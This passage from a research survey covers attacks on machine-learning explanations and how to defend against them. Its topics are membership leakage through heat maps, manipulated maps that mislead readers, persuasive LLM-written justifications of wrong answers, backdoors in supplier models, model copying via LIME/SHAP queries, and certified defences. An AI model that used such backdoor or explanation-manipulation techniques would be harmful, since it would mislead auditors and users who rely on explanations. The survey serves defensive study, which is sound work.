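Private training also doesn't protect the person whose case the system explains, unless that person's record was in the training data. Protecting that person requires adding noise to the explanation. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) adds Laplace noise in proportion to $\Delta/\eta$, where $\Delta$ is the most the explanation can change between two inputs that the noise must make hard to tell apart, and $\eta$ is the privacy budget. If the summed difference between two applicants' maps can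 be as large as 2 and the budget is 1, each score gets noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8, which would obscure scores between −1 and 1.

### Do stable explanations leak more?

Stability by itself doesn't determine how much an explanation leaks. A constant map and the bank's gradient map are both perfectly stable, but the constant map reveals nothing, while the gradient map reveals the whole model.

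Stability helps in one respect to protect the person whose input is explained. If the maps of nearby inputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in summed absolute value, Laplace noise proportional to $\varepsilon/\eta$ is enough to hide which of those inputs the system explained. More stable maps therefore need less noise. The protection covers only inputs within the stability radius, so it may not hide an attribute such as gender if changing it moves the input outside that radius.

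*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct experiment on training data. It altered maps to reduce membership leakage and measured their sensitivity before and after. Sensitivity is the largest change in a map under small changes to the input. The table gives the results for two explainers on a traffic-sign classifier. Saliency is the absolute gradient map, and Deconvolution is a variant that passes gradients back through the network differently. "Members found" is the share of training images that the attacker identified at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

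| Change to the map | Saliency: members found | Saliency: sensitivity | Deconvolution: members found | Deconvolution: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | – | 6.6% | – |
| Clip extreme scores | 1.7% | −10% | 0.5% | −5% |
| Set weak scores to zero | 0% | +114% | 0.1% | +65% |
| Add noise | 0.1% | −88% | 0% | −85% |

All three changes reduced leakage, but setting weak scores to zero made the maps much less stable. This is probably because a score near the cut-off can jump to or from zero after a tiny change in the input.

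The stability gain from noise is doubtful. Adding fresh noise to each map should push the two maps further apart, and adding the same noise to both should leave the distance between them unchanged. A fall of 88% therefore suggests that the measure was relative to the size of the map, which noise inflates, so an analyst wouldn't necessarily see a steadier map.

Other explainers gave mixed results. ProtoDash explains a prediction by showing similar examples, and on CIFAR-10 the settings that made it more stable also made it leak more. With Integrated Gradients, adjusting one setting involved a trade-off between stability and privacy on traffic signs but improved both on CIFAR-10. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that their full method, which also tunes the explainers' settings, reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% with an average utility loss below 3.3%. But they define utility as low sensitivity,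 so the utility figure does not measure whether the protected maps are faithful.

This evidence suggests that changing explanations to protect privacy can make them less stable for some explainers and settings, but it does not show a general conflict between stability and privacy. No published experiment seems to have tested the reverse effect by training a model for stable maps, with a method such as X-TRADES, and measuring how much more or less its maps leak.

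Sharma and colleagues' own defence, TIER, doesn't fill the gap because it isn't designed to stop anyone from scrambling a map. It instead trains the model to keep its predictions steady when someone masks the pixels with the largest gradients. On CIFAR-100, this cut the attack's balanced accuracy (where 0.5 is guessing) from between 0.79 and 0.87 to about 0.59, and the model's accuracy fell from 48% to 42%. A measure of the maps' faithfulness, already low at 0.03 to 0.06, fell to around zero.

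Ordinary adversarial training protected GradCAM maps well in Hahnemann and colleagues' tests, but *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) reports that current methods of training for robustness seem to make inference attacks more successful. That evidence comes from attacks on predictions, so it doesn't show whether the maps of robustly trained models also leak more.

### Secrecy against checking

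A privacy defence and a check for manipulation ask for different things from the same explanation:

| | Protecting secrets | Checking for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance scores | Coarse or noisy | Exact |
| Repeated requests | Limited, or always the same answer | As many as the auditor needs |
| Details of the explainer and its random choices | Partly secret | Open to inspection |
| Old reports | Deleted early | Kept for later audits |

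Suppose a service adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every relevance score. Two requests for the same input then return scores that typically differ by about 0.28. The equal and Lipschitz constraints require identical inputs to have identical maps, so fresh noise is incompatible with both if they apply to the maps that people receive. The similar constraint can still hold with high probability if its threshold is well above the noise.

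An auditor could still notice a large manipulation, since a shift of 0.5 in one score is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. If membership shifts a score by only 0.05, an attacker learns very little from one request. But averaging 100 requests reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, which makes the membership shift 2.5 times the standard deviation too. Averaging many answers to get an exact map therefore gives an auditor and an attacker the same power.

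The service could instead store each noisy map and return it whenever someone repeats the request. The auditor would get the same result each time, but repeating the request would no longer test whether the underlying map is right. An attacker could still average the maps of slightly different inputs, since each has its own noise. This works best when the underlying maps are stable, so stability helps the attacker here. Using the same noise for every input would stop averaging from removing it, but Integrated Gradients gives its reference input a map of zeros. Anyone who asked about that input would receive only the noise and could subtract it from every other map.

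Noise also makes a map less faithful. Adding independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to each of $d$ scores raises the expected infidelity, as Yeh and colleagues measure it, by $d s^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the test perturbations. In the earlier two-feature example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would give the exact map the same expected infidelity as a blank one.

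Auditors who compare groups can tolerate much more noise than customers who check a single decision. If a service adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each person's recourse cost, the average for 1,000 people is typically off by about 0.3. The auditor can still detect a substantial gap between two groups, so the noise makes this kind of audit less precise but does not prevent it.

The conflict is more severe when the auditor wants exactly the information that the privacy guarantee is meant to protect. An auditor who uses explanations to test whether the owner trained on a particular record is carrying out membership inference. With a privacy budget of $\eta = 1$, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect that record at most 2.7% of the time, because $e^1 \times 1\% \approx 2.7\%$. A requirement for reliable detection is therefore incompatible with the guarantee. The guarantee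 doesn't limit how clearly explanations may reveal that an owner retrained the model to deceive, because it only covers models that the *same* procedure trained on almost the same data, and deceptive retraining is a different procedure.

An owner can reduce the conflict by giving exact explanations to an auditor bound by confidentiality and noisy ones to everyone else, but customers would then have to trust the auditor. Cryptographic proofs that explanations are correct remove some of the need for trust. However, a system that hides the weights but releases exact LIME scores may still help someone copy the model. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that used LIME or SHAP to choose its queries and closely copied a simple medical classifier with 100 requests. In principle, a bank could prove that it computed an explanation correctly and added properly drawn noise, but it would have to keep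 the noise secret. The customer could verify the calculation but would still receive a less accurate explanation.

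## What the person reading the explanation can notice

An attacker who looks for secrets in explanations can succeed even if nobody else reads them. Most other attackers need a person to read the explanation and draw the wrong conclusion. The conflicts between defences against these attackers are mostly stated as distances between explanation maps, which don't show whether anyone would be misled.

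### Comparing the input, the label and the map

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) sorts attacks by what a person can see. The usual definition of an adversarial example requires only that nobody notices the change to the input. But someone who also sees the label may notice that it's wrong, and someone who sees the explanation can check it against the input, the label and their own judgement.

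Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, altered a photograph of a jeep so that a classifier called it an ambulance. The photograph also contains a red cross, which the explanation of the wrong label highlighted. Suppose there are some trees in the background too. The main combinations are then:

| Label | Map highlights | Attack | What the person can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
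| Jeep | Trees | Prediction-preserving | The label fits the picture but the map looks absurd |
| Ambulance | Red cross | Targeted dual | The map supports the wrong label |
| Ambulance | Body of the vehicle, as before | Explanation-preserving | The map suits either label, so only the picture reveals the error |
| Ambulance | Trees | Untargeted dual | The label doesn't fit the picture, and the map doesn't fit the label |

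Of the three maps, the red cross is the most dangerous to show with the wrong label, because it gives the person a reason to believe that label. The attack can also work with the unchanged map, because it doesn't contradict the label. Vadillo and colleagues think the hardest attack to carry out unnoticed is a complete mismatch, as in the last row.

An absurd map has the opposite effect when the label is correct. The prediction-preserving attacker wants the person to notice the trees and reject the label, just as the malware attacker wants the analyst to dismiss a correct alarm. So an absurd map protects people only if it's a reliable sign of a wrong label.

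Vadillo and colleagues also describe an attack that confirms a person's own mistake. If a doctor wrongly thinks a scan is healthy and the model would have disagreed, the attacker makes the model agree, so the doctor has no disagreement to notice.

What an attacker can get away with depends on who is looking:

| Situation | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Nobody has time to check, as in a self-driving car | A wrong label; the explanation doesn't matter |
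| The person has no expertise | Almost any label and explanation |
| The person has some expertise | An explanation that fits the visible features or the label |
| The person is an expert | An ambiguous input or explanation |
| The explanation matters more than the label, as when deciding how to repair a machine | A wrong explanation, even with the correct label |

These are arguments about how people would react, and Vadillo and colleagues didn't test them on people. They put malware classification in the second row because its decision criteria are often hidden from users. A trained malware analyst would belong further down the table.

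### When distance misjudges the harm

If each region of the photograph counts as one feature, moving all the relevance from the vehicle to the red cross changes the map by the same distance as moving it to the trees. An untargeted dual attacker succeeds equally with either change, but a map that highlights the trees is much more likely to alert the reader.

What matters to the defender is how often people act on a wrong label:

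$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{wrong label}) \times P(\text{person accepts it} \mid \text{wrong label, map})$$

Suppose an attacker flips 100 labels, and people accept 40 of them if the map stays on the vehicle, 60 if it moves to the cross and 10 if it moves to the trees. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the map's location can affect acceptance, which the last step of the three-step dilemma leaves out. A change-on-flip defence that moves the map to the trees reduces the harm from 40 cases to 10, even though the untargeted dual attacker now meets the formal goal every time, so the formal conflict overstates the harm. If the defence moves the map to the cross instead, the harm rises to 60 cases, and the distance does not indicate this increase.

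All three acceptance rates might be nearly the same for a person with no expertise. Defending the map would then achieve little, and the defender would do better to prevent wrong labels.

Distance measures can also exaggerate changes that hardly matter to a reader. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) changed two words in a patient's description of heartburn, replacing "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked". "Heartburn" stayed at the top of the LIME explanation, and "puked" appeared instead of "vomit". The similarity between the two explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

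How vulnerable LIME appeared also depended on the measure of similarity. With success defined as reducing the similarity to 60%, attacks always succeeded under Kendall's measure, which is very sensitive to changes in order. Under a weighted measure of overlap, they succeeded on 5% of the texts in one dataset and 14% in the other. Burger and colleagues attribute the high success rate mainly to LIME's own randomness. They propose treating synonyms as partial matches, which is closer to how a person would compare the lists.

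### Do people notice?

*Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020) points out that researchers have rarely tested heat maps on people, and that studies need to check whether a distortion is noticeable. There seems to be no published study of how often people notice that an attacker has manipulated an image heat map by altering the input, though a few experiments have tested something similar.

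Stock and Cisse showed people adversarial images and asked whether the model's label was relevant. The attack had reduced the classifier's accuracy from 77% to 8%. People agreed with 22% of the labels when they saw the whole image, and with 31% when they saw only the eight patches that LIME ranked highest.

Stock and Cisse concluded that explanations mitigate the effect of adversarial examples by making the labels seem more reasonable to users. This is a security concern because people accepted more of the labels that the attack had produced, though the attacker hadn't tried to control the explanation. But some of the labels named an object that really was in the picture, so agreeing with them wasn't always a mistake. Hiding the rest of the picture also removed evidence against the label, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people see a map alongside the full image.

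Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, tested heat maps over text. Each participant saw 25 film reviews, each with a positive or negative label and a GradCAM map of the words supporting it. For some reviews, the researchers reversed the model's label and showed the map for the reversed label. Participants rated how much they agreed that the label was correct on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.58 for reversed labels and 3.74 for the model's own labels.

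The difference of 0.16 was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but very small, given that participants could read the reviews and judge for themselves. The model was right about only 87% of reviews, so reversing its label sometimes made the label correct. If ratings depended only on whether the label was right, adjusting for these cases would widen the difference to only about 0.22.

Careless reading may explain much of this. The 140 participants in the analysis were online workers, and Schneider and colleagues excluded only workers who spent less than 5 seconds per question or always gave the same answer. The study also had no group without heat maps, so the maps may not have caused the misplaced agreement.

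People did better when they were asked to judge the map itself. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022), 32 people rated maps for ten images, some of which were blurred. For the blurred images, they rated the undistorted map the most truthful, at 7.83 out of 10. But an attacker, unlike blur, can deliberately make a misleading map convincing.

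### Keeping trust in wrong answers

Language models can justify an answer in fluent prose, so an attacker may be able to influence people without changing the input or the model's answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested this on 205 people from a US university and an online work platform. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong.

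The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, write explanations that varied in their kind of reasoning (such as an analogy or a step-by-step argument), evidence (such as citations or a proof), tone (neutral, flattering or empathetic) and visual formatting. They used smaller models to check that each explanation followed its instructions, and removed the least convincing ones.

The table shows average trust. The figures for all answers combine the study's averages for each stated reason for trusting or distrusting an answer.

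| Group of answers | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.43 | 4.81 |
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

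Fan and colleagues emphasise the near tie among participants who relied on the explanation, which was the stated reason for about 65% of ratings. But this comparison leaves out many of the people best able to spot an error, because someone who recognises a wrong answer is likely to give prior knowledge as the reason for their rating instead. Overall, participants trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale, so they could tell the difference, but only slightly.

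More worryingly, people trusted wrong answers to hard questions slightly more than correct ones. The same happened in health and business, where mistakes could have serious consequences. The participants weren't professionals in these fields, though, and experts might have done better.

Explanations with citations or statistics earned the most consistent trust across subjects, and a neutral tone usually worked better than flattery or empathy. The most effective combination raised trust by 0.91 points, though this may be partly due to chance because the study compared many combinations. Five of the ten most persuasive combinations and all ten of the least persuasive used equations or proofs. The study used proofs only for mathematics and logic, so each of those combinations probably had few ratings.

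Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than correct ones, while the gap was 0.56 for people with a bachelor's degree and 0.59 for those with a master's. Fan and colleagues also describe people who strongly trusted AI beforehand as especially vulnerable, because they still rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.61 on average. But they rated their trust in correct answers at 5.78, a larger gap than in the other trust groups, so they were better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones even though they trusted too much overall.

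The experiment measured stated trust, which may differ from how people act when a decision affects them. It compared wrong answers with correct ones, all with explanations, so it shows that persuasive explanations can accompany misplaced trust, but not how much trust the explanations add.

### Helping people judge whether the prediction is right

These experiments suggest a further requirement: an explanation should help people trust correct predictions more than wrong ones. If $T$ is a person's trust, the quantity of interest is

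$$G = \mathbb{E}[T \mid \text{correct prediction}] - \mathbb{E}[T \mid \text{wrong prediction}]$$

An explanation helps if $G$ is larger with it than without it. In Fan and colleagues' study, $G$ was about 0.37 overall and −0.20 for hard questions, but they had no condition without explanations to compare these with.

A stable and accurate map may not help a reader spot the model's mistakes. The signed map in the earlier two-feature example is stable and accurate, but it is the same for every input that the model labels A. If the model labels 100 inputs A and is wrong about ten of them, someone who sees the map can't pick out those ten any better than someone who sees only the label.

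The reversed film reviews show the same gap. Schneider and colleagues distinguish *explanation fidelity*, which is how closely an explanation matches the honest explanation of the reported label, from *decision fidelity*, which is whether the input and the explanation together lead to the model's real decision. The map for a reversed label can have perfect explanation fidelity and still support the wrong conclusion.

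An explainer can't meet the new requirement by itself, because it has access to the model and the input but not the correct answer. It has to show something people can check against their own knowledge. A map that highlights a ruler beside a skin lesion can alert a doctor, who knows that rulers don't cause cancer. Schneider and colleagues proved that some deception is impossible to detect without such knowledge. For example, a system that consistently labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats, with matching explanations, seems correct to anyone who doesn't know what the animals are.

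Even people with relevant knowledge may need more than a heat map. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, includes an experiment in which heat maps helped people find misleading patterns that a model had learned, but only under some conditions. Concept-based explanations helped more.

Asking people whether they trust an explanation doesn't test this requirement. In a study of training methods for better maps, Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students to rate whether each map gave them enough information and made them trust the model's classification. Maps that increased trust equally in correct and wrong predictions would score well on the trust question but leave $G$ unchanged. A better test would include wrong labels and manipulated maps, and count how often people accept wrong labels and reject correct ones, with and without the maps.

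## Defending against several attackers at once

Tests on readers can show that a map misleads people, but they can't stop an attacker from making a misleading map. A defender who expects several attackers has to combine technical defences without letting one undo another. The options include proving limits on what an attack can do, using several explainers, separating the explanation from the alarm, and sending doubtful cases to a person.

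### Proving limits on an attack

A certificate is a proof, calculated for one input, that no attack within a stated limit can have a certain effect. Unlike a good test result, it still holds when somebody invents a better attack. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) describes research on certificates for explanations as still emerging.

The linear-region method certifies gradient maps. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one, so the gradient there is constant. Lee and colleagues (2019) calculate the largest ball around an input that fits inside its region, and the gradient map is identical everywhere in that ball. Noppel and Wressnegger note that this guarantee doesn't extend to every explainer.

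The label can still flip inside the ball. In the earlier two-feature example, a single linear region covers both sides of the boundary. But the defender can certify the label with little extra work. Within the region, the distance from $x$ to the boundary between the predicted class $c$ and another class $k$ is

$$\frac{f_c(x) - f_k(x)}{\lVert \nabla f_c(x) - \nabla f_k(x) \rVert_2}$$

For the input (0.52, 0.48), this gives 0.08/2.83, or about 0.028. Neither the label nor the map can change within the region's radius or the distance to the nearest such boundary, whichever is smaller.

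Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, take a different approach that works with any explainer whose scores have fixed limits. They add random noise to many copies of the input and compute a map for each. In each map, a feature gets a 1 if it is among the highest-scoring features (for example, the top 10%) and a 0 otherwise. Its smoothed score is the share of maps in which it gets a 1.

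Let $\bar h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th highest smoothed score, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, $\rho$ the largest Euclidean distance the attacker can move the input, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. At least $i$ of the top $K$ features stay in the top $K$ if

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_{[i]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar h_{[2K-i]}$$

Suppose an analyst reads the top ten features, $\rho$ is a quarter of $\sigma$, and the seventh feature has a smoothed score of 0.80. The left side is then 0.63. If the thirteenth feature scores 0.63 or less, at least seven of the ten features stay in the top ten under any attack within the limit.

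The proof requires a lot of computation. With SmoothGrad's usual 50 copies, the sampling error alone made the bound useless for ImageNet photographs, so Levine and colleagues used 8,192. Even then, they got useful bounds only after replacing the relevance scores with ones and zeros, or something close to it, which discards detail. The certified changes were also tiny, with $\rho = 0.03$ in the main ImageNet results. By the same measure, changing every colour value in such an image by 8/255, a common limit in attack experiments, moves it by about 12.

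*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately. A pixel counts as important if it ranks in the top $K$% in more than 75% of the noisy copies, and as unimportant if it falls outside the top $K$% in more than 75% of them. Otherwise the method abstains and colours the pixel grey. With the default noise, the result holds for changes of up to 0.10.

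One study compared 12 explainers on five ImageNet classifiers. At the level of individual pixels, it could certify almost nothing for plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. RISE, which averages the model's scores over random masks, and LRP, which passes relevance backwards through the layers, gave the best balance of robustness, accurate location and faithfulness. When the explainers were applied to the network's last layer instead, plain gradients had one of the highest certification rates, but only because their maps showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. In tests with four photographs in a grid, these maps located the right photograph no better than chance. A defender who chose an explainer by its certification rate could therefore end up with a map that barely changes from image to image.

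Both smoothing certificates apply to all nearby inputs, whatever their label, so they help an explanation-preserving attacker.

*EnsembleSHAP*, the voting method described earlier, was the first to offer a certificate against that attacker. In a separate test on film reviews containing backdoor triggers, the five words it ranked most important included 89% of the trigger words on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values.

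The voting scheme also limits scrambling when the label stays the same, although *EnsembleSHAP* doesn't present this as a guarantee. With $d$ features, the relevance of feature $i$ is $1/d$ times the share of groups containing $i$ that vote for the predicted label. Since an attacker can change only the votes of groups with a modified feature, the relevance of an unmodified feature $i$ can change by at most

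$$\frac{1}{d}\,\Pr(\text{group contains a modified feature} \mid \text{group contains } i)$$

This is a small change if the groups are small and the attacker modifies few features. One system can therefore offer some protection against both attackers in the malware scene, as the earlier analysis of stability within a class suggested.

*FAME* (2026) looks for a small set of features that, if left unchanged, guarantees the label however the other features vary within an allowed range. This suits malware, where attackers can add features more easily than remove them. But one input can have several valid sets, so a dishonest owner could still choose the most convenient one. *Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies which internal components of a network carry out a task, and its guarantee holds under limited edits to the dataset used to find them.

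| Certificate | Attackers it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regions | Those who change the map, using small changes to the input | Flipping the label, unless the defender also checks the distance to the boundary |
| Levine and colleagues; Anani and colleagues | Those who change which features rank highest | Flipping the label while keeping the map |
| *EnsembleSHAP* | Those who flip the label and hide the features they modified | Attacks that modify many features |
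| *FAME* | Those who flip the label without touching the named features | Changes to the named features; a choice between valid explanations |
| *Certified Circuits* | Those who edit the dataset used to find the components | Changes to the input being explained |

None of these certificates shows that a supplier built the model honestly. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a reliable model and a compromised one that have identical accuracy, calibration and coverage on the certification data. Certifying the faithfulness and stability of their explanations distinguishes the two. The example proves that checking predictions alone can miss a compromised model. It doesn't prove that checking explanations will catch every one, which is doubtful because some backdoors also control the heat map.

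### Averaging explainers or hiding the choice

Attacks built for one explainer often fail against another. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) therefore averages the maps of three explainers: absolute gradients, LRP and Guided Backpropagation, a gradient variant that keeps only positive signals. The attacker knew the model and exactly how the maps were averaged, and tried to make each image's map look like another image's. The table shows how far the attack succeeded on 100 images.

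| Explainer | Increase in correlation with the attacker's map | Increase in overlap of the top 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradients | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 |

Averaging helped, but an attack that raises the correlation by 0.54 is still successful by most standards. In a second test, the attacker tried to erase all relevance from a square in the middle of the map. The average kept 14% of the original relevance there, compared with 1% to 6% for the single explainers. The attack on the average also altered the images least, so a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap.

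The average can be a good explanation in its own right. In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), Rieger and Hansen removed the regions ranked highest in each map and measured how quickly the model's score fell. On five ImageNet networks, the average did at least as well as the best single explainer.

Neither paper tested an attacker who wants to keep the explanation map unchanged, and averaging maps could make that attack easier. If a trigger's relevance rises by 0.3 in one explainer's map and falls by 0.3 in another's, the average doesn't change. Showing the maps separately, or raising an alarm when they disagree, would force the attacker to preserve each one. But explainers often disagree on clean inputs too.

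Rieger and Hansen also considered a defender who keeps the explainer secret or picks one at random. Attacks on Guided Backpropagation transferred poorly to LRP, so an outsider who guesses the wrong explainer achieves much less. But the secrecy ends if somebody leaks the choice or works it out from the maps, and an attacker who knows the candidates can attack all of them at once.

An auditor has a stronger objection, because a hidden choice lets the owner try every explainer and report the most convenient result. If five explainers each independently hide a discriminatory feature in 30% of cases, then in 83% of cases at least one of them hides it ($1 - 0.7^5$). A claim that the choice was random doesn't help if nobody can check it.

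One possible solution is to publish the list of explainers in advance and let the owner and the customer jointly generate the random number that selects one, as the proof system for LIME does for its artificial inputs. The attacker couldn't predict the choice when preparing the input, and the owner couldn't change it afterwards. The system would also have to use the same explainer each time an input is resubmitted, or an attacker could keep resubmitting it until the system picked a favourable one.

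### A stable map and a separate alarm

The requirements that an explanation stay stable and that it change when the prediction flips conflict only if they apply to the same output. A system could show the user a stable map and send a second, more sensitive signal to a security team. No published experiment seems to have tested this proposal against both kinds of attacker.

Some evidence supports the individual parts. Noppel and Wressnegger describe work on Bayesian networks, which represent their weights as probability distributions, and suggest showing an uncertainty score alongside each relevance score. Anani and colleagues' maps have a similar division between coloured pixels, which are stable, and grey ones. An unusually large grey area could serve as an alarm, but not with explainers for which nearly every pixel is normally grey.

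The alarm could instead check whether the label changes when the system smooths the input, which requires no map. This check caught nearly all the attacked images in Zhang and colleagues' experiment until they adapted the attack to it. Attackers would then have to fool two outputs instead of one, but experience with earlier detectors suggests they often can.

Keeping the alarm private would be safer, because an attacker who can see it can adjust an input until the alarm stops. Extra outputs also leak information. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* describes an attack that identified training records more successfully with access to the system's uncertainty estimates.

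### Sending doubtful cases to a person

If an input's margin exceeds the attacker's budget, the attacker can't flip the prediction, so requiring the explanation to stay stable doesn't conflict with requiring it to change when the prediction flips. A system could answer only for such inputs and refer the rest to a person.

Randomised smoothing provides a way to measure the margin. The system classifies many noisy copies of the input and reports the label that most of them receive. If a share $p > 0.5$ of the copies receive that label, it can't change within a radius of at least

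$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With a noise level of 0.15, certifying a radius of 0.10 requires about 75% of the noisy copies to agree on the label, plus an allowance for sampling error. Anani and colleagues used the same noise level, radius and threshold for pixels. One set of noisy copies could therefore certify both the label and parts of the map, and the system could refer any input for which too few copies agree on the label.

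The main drawback is the number of referrals. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model described earlier, attacks changed the prediction from correct to incorrect for at least 41% of all test images. A system that used this model and referred every image without enough margin would refer at least 41% of them.

An attacker can also exploit the referrals. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* discusses conformal prediction, which returns a set of several labels when the model is unsure. Small changes to an input can make this set much larger, so an attacker could flood the reviewers with doubtful cases. The method's guarantee that the set usually contains the right label also depends on new inputs resembling the calibration data, and manipulated inputs may not resemble it.

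### Predicting which defences will clash

Testing every combination of defences takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for rules that predict how defences will interact. In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) conjecture that many side effects come from overfitting (doing better on training data than on new data) and from memorising individual records.

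They list factors that influence both defences and attacks, such as the size of the model and how differently it behaves on training records and other records. For each defence and each attack, they note whether it becomes more effective as the factor increases or decreases. If a defence and an attack both become more effective as the same factor increases, the defence may help the attacker. For example, adversarial training increases the difference between a model's behaviour on training records and on other records, which membership inference exploits.

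The factors can lead to opposite predictions, though. Adversarial training also moves most training records further from the class boundary, which should make membership inference harder, but experiments have found that it becomes easier. A user of the table therefore has to judge which factor matters most. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan used their framework to predict two interactions that nobody had studied. Their experiments supported both predictions, which is encouraging, but two predictions are a very small test.

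Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, ask whether a developer can combine two existing defences without modifying them. Szyller and Asokan had already found exceptions to the simple rule that defences are compatible if and only if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). Adversarial training tends to erase watermarks, which are hidden behaviours that developers train into a model so that they can recognise copies. Differential privacy can also conflict with watermarks. But adversarial training worked well with dataset inference, a form of fingerprinting that recognises a copy from its behaviour on the original's training data.

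Duddu and colleagues' method, Def\Con, predicts a conflict in two situations:

- The later defence removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on. Many watermarks are backdoors, for instance, so a defence against backdoors may remove them.
- The later defence overwrites changes that the earlier one made.

They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs, so guessing scores 50%. On eight combinations from earlier research, Def\Con scored 90% and the simple rule 40%. On 30 new combinations they tested themselves, Def\Con scored 86% and the simple rule 36%. Def\Con is clearly better than the simple rule, but the result on the eight earlier combinations could depend on a single pair.

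Both frameworks treat an explanation as a defence, because it can reveal discrimination. The 2023 framework also links explanations to membership inference, since explainers tend to describe a model's behaviour more accurately on records the model was trained on. But neither includes manipulated explanations among its risks, so neither can be used to predict whether stability training helps an explanation-preserving attacker.

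Def\Con's first rule fits one known conflict, in which stability training removes the disturbance that detectors rely on when they read explanation maps. But Def\Con checks for later defences that undermine earlier ones, and in this case the earlier defence, stability training, undermines the later detector. To cover explanations, the rule would have to check in both directions.

### A worked choice for a malware-detection service

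Suppose a company screens Android apps with a model from an outside supplier. One attacker adds features to malware so that it passes as benign, the supplier may have hidden a backdoor in the model, and a customer wants to copy the model by sending it many apps. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* advises developers to rank their goals before building anything. This company considers missed malware the worst outcome and will give up computing time and some detail in the explanations to prevent it.

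The company defends against the supplier first, because cleaning the model last could undo its robustness. Noppel and Wressnegger describe fine-pruning, which alternates between removing parts of the network and retraining it on clean data. They expect it to remove backdoors that control explanations as well as ordinary ones, but nobody seems to have tested this thoroughly. The company then trains the cleaned model to classify apps from only a few of their features and runs the voting scheme itself, so the supplier can't tamper with the votes or the explanations.

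Suppose the system describes each app by 200 features, each present or absent, and every vote uses a random group of 10. If an attacker changes 10 features, about 41% of the groups contain a changed feature. A label with more than 91% of the votes therefore keeps its majority whichever 10 features the attacker changes. The company can accept those labels and send the other apps to an analyst, along with the features that contributed most to the votes.

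This works on the app the company receives, without the original for comparison. If 95% of the groups vote "benign", no app that differs from it in ten or fewer features gets the label "malicious", so an evader can't have made it by changing up to ten features of an app the system would have caught. The same reasoning covers a supplier's trigger of up to ten features, because it doesn't depend on how the model decides each vote.

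This protection requires small groups. With groups of 40 features, at least one of the ten changed features would appear in 90% of the groups, and the attacker could flip almost any label. But groups of ten may contain too few features to recognise malware. The votes would then often be split, and the analysts would have too much work. The company has to find a workable group size by testing.

Web addresses are a particular problem because an evader can add them freely. Thirty changed features would appear in 81% of the groups. The company could leave rarely used addresses out of the feature list, though the model would lose some accuracy. Doing so would also have removed the ten-address trigger in Noppel's experiment. A supplier who taught the model to treat a whole family of malware as benign wouldn't need a trigger, and only tests on independently labelled malware could reveal the tampering.

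To slow down the copier, the company limits the number of requests and gives customers only the label and an unscored list of the top features. The certificate against hidden changes covers which features make the list, so removing the scores doesn't weaken it. Adding noise might weaken it, because noise could push a modified feature off the list. Only the analysts see the vote shares, which would help both the copier and the evader.

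The company uses dataset inference to recognise stolen copies of its model, because fine-pruning might erase a watermark. Dataset inference depends on the model behaving differently on its training data, so it could become less reliable if the company later adopted differential privacy to protect the people or firms whose data the model was trained on.

| Attacker | Main defence | Side effect to test |
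|---|---|---|
| Evader | Voting on small groups; referral of close votes | Lower accuracy; too many referrals |
| Supplier | Fine-pruning; independent tests; the company's own voting code | Loss of accuracy on rare malware |
| Copier | Few requests; unscored lists; dataset inference | Customers can't check the explanations in detail |

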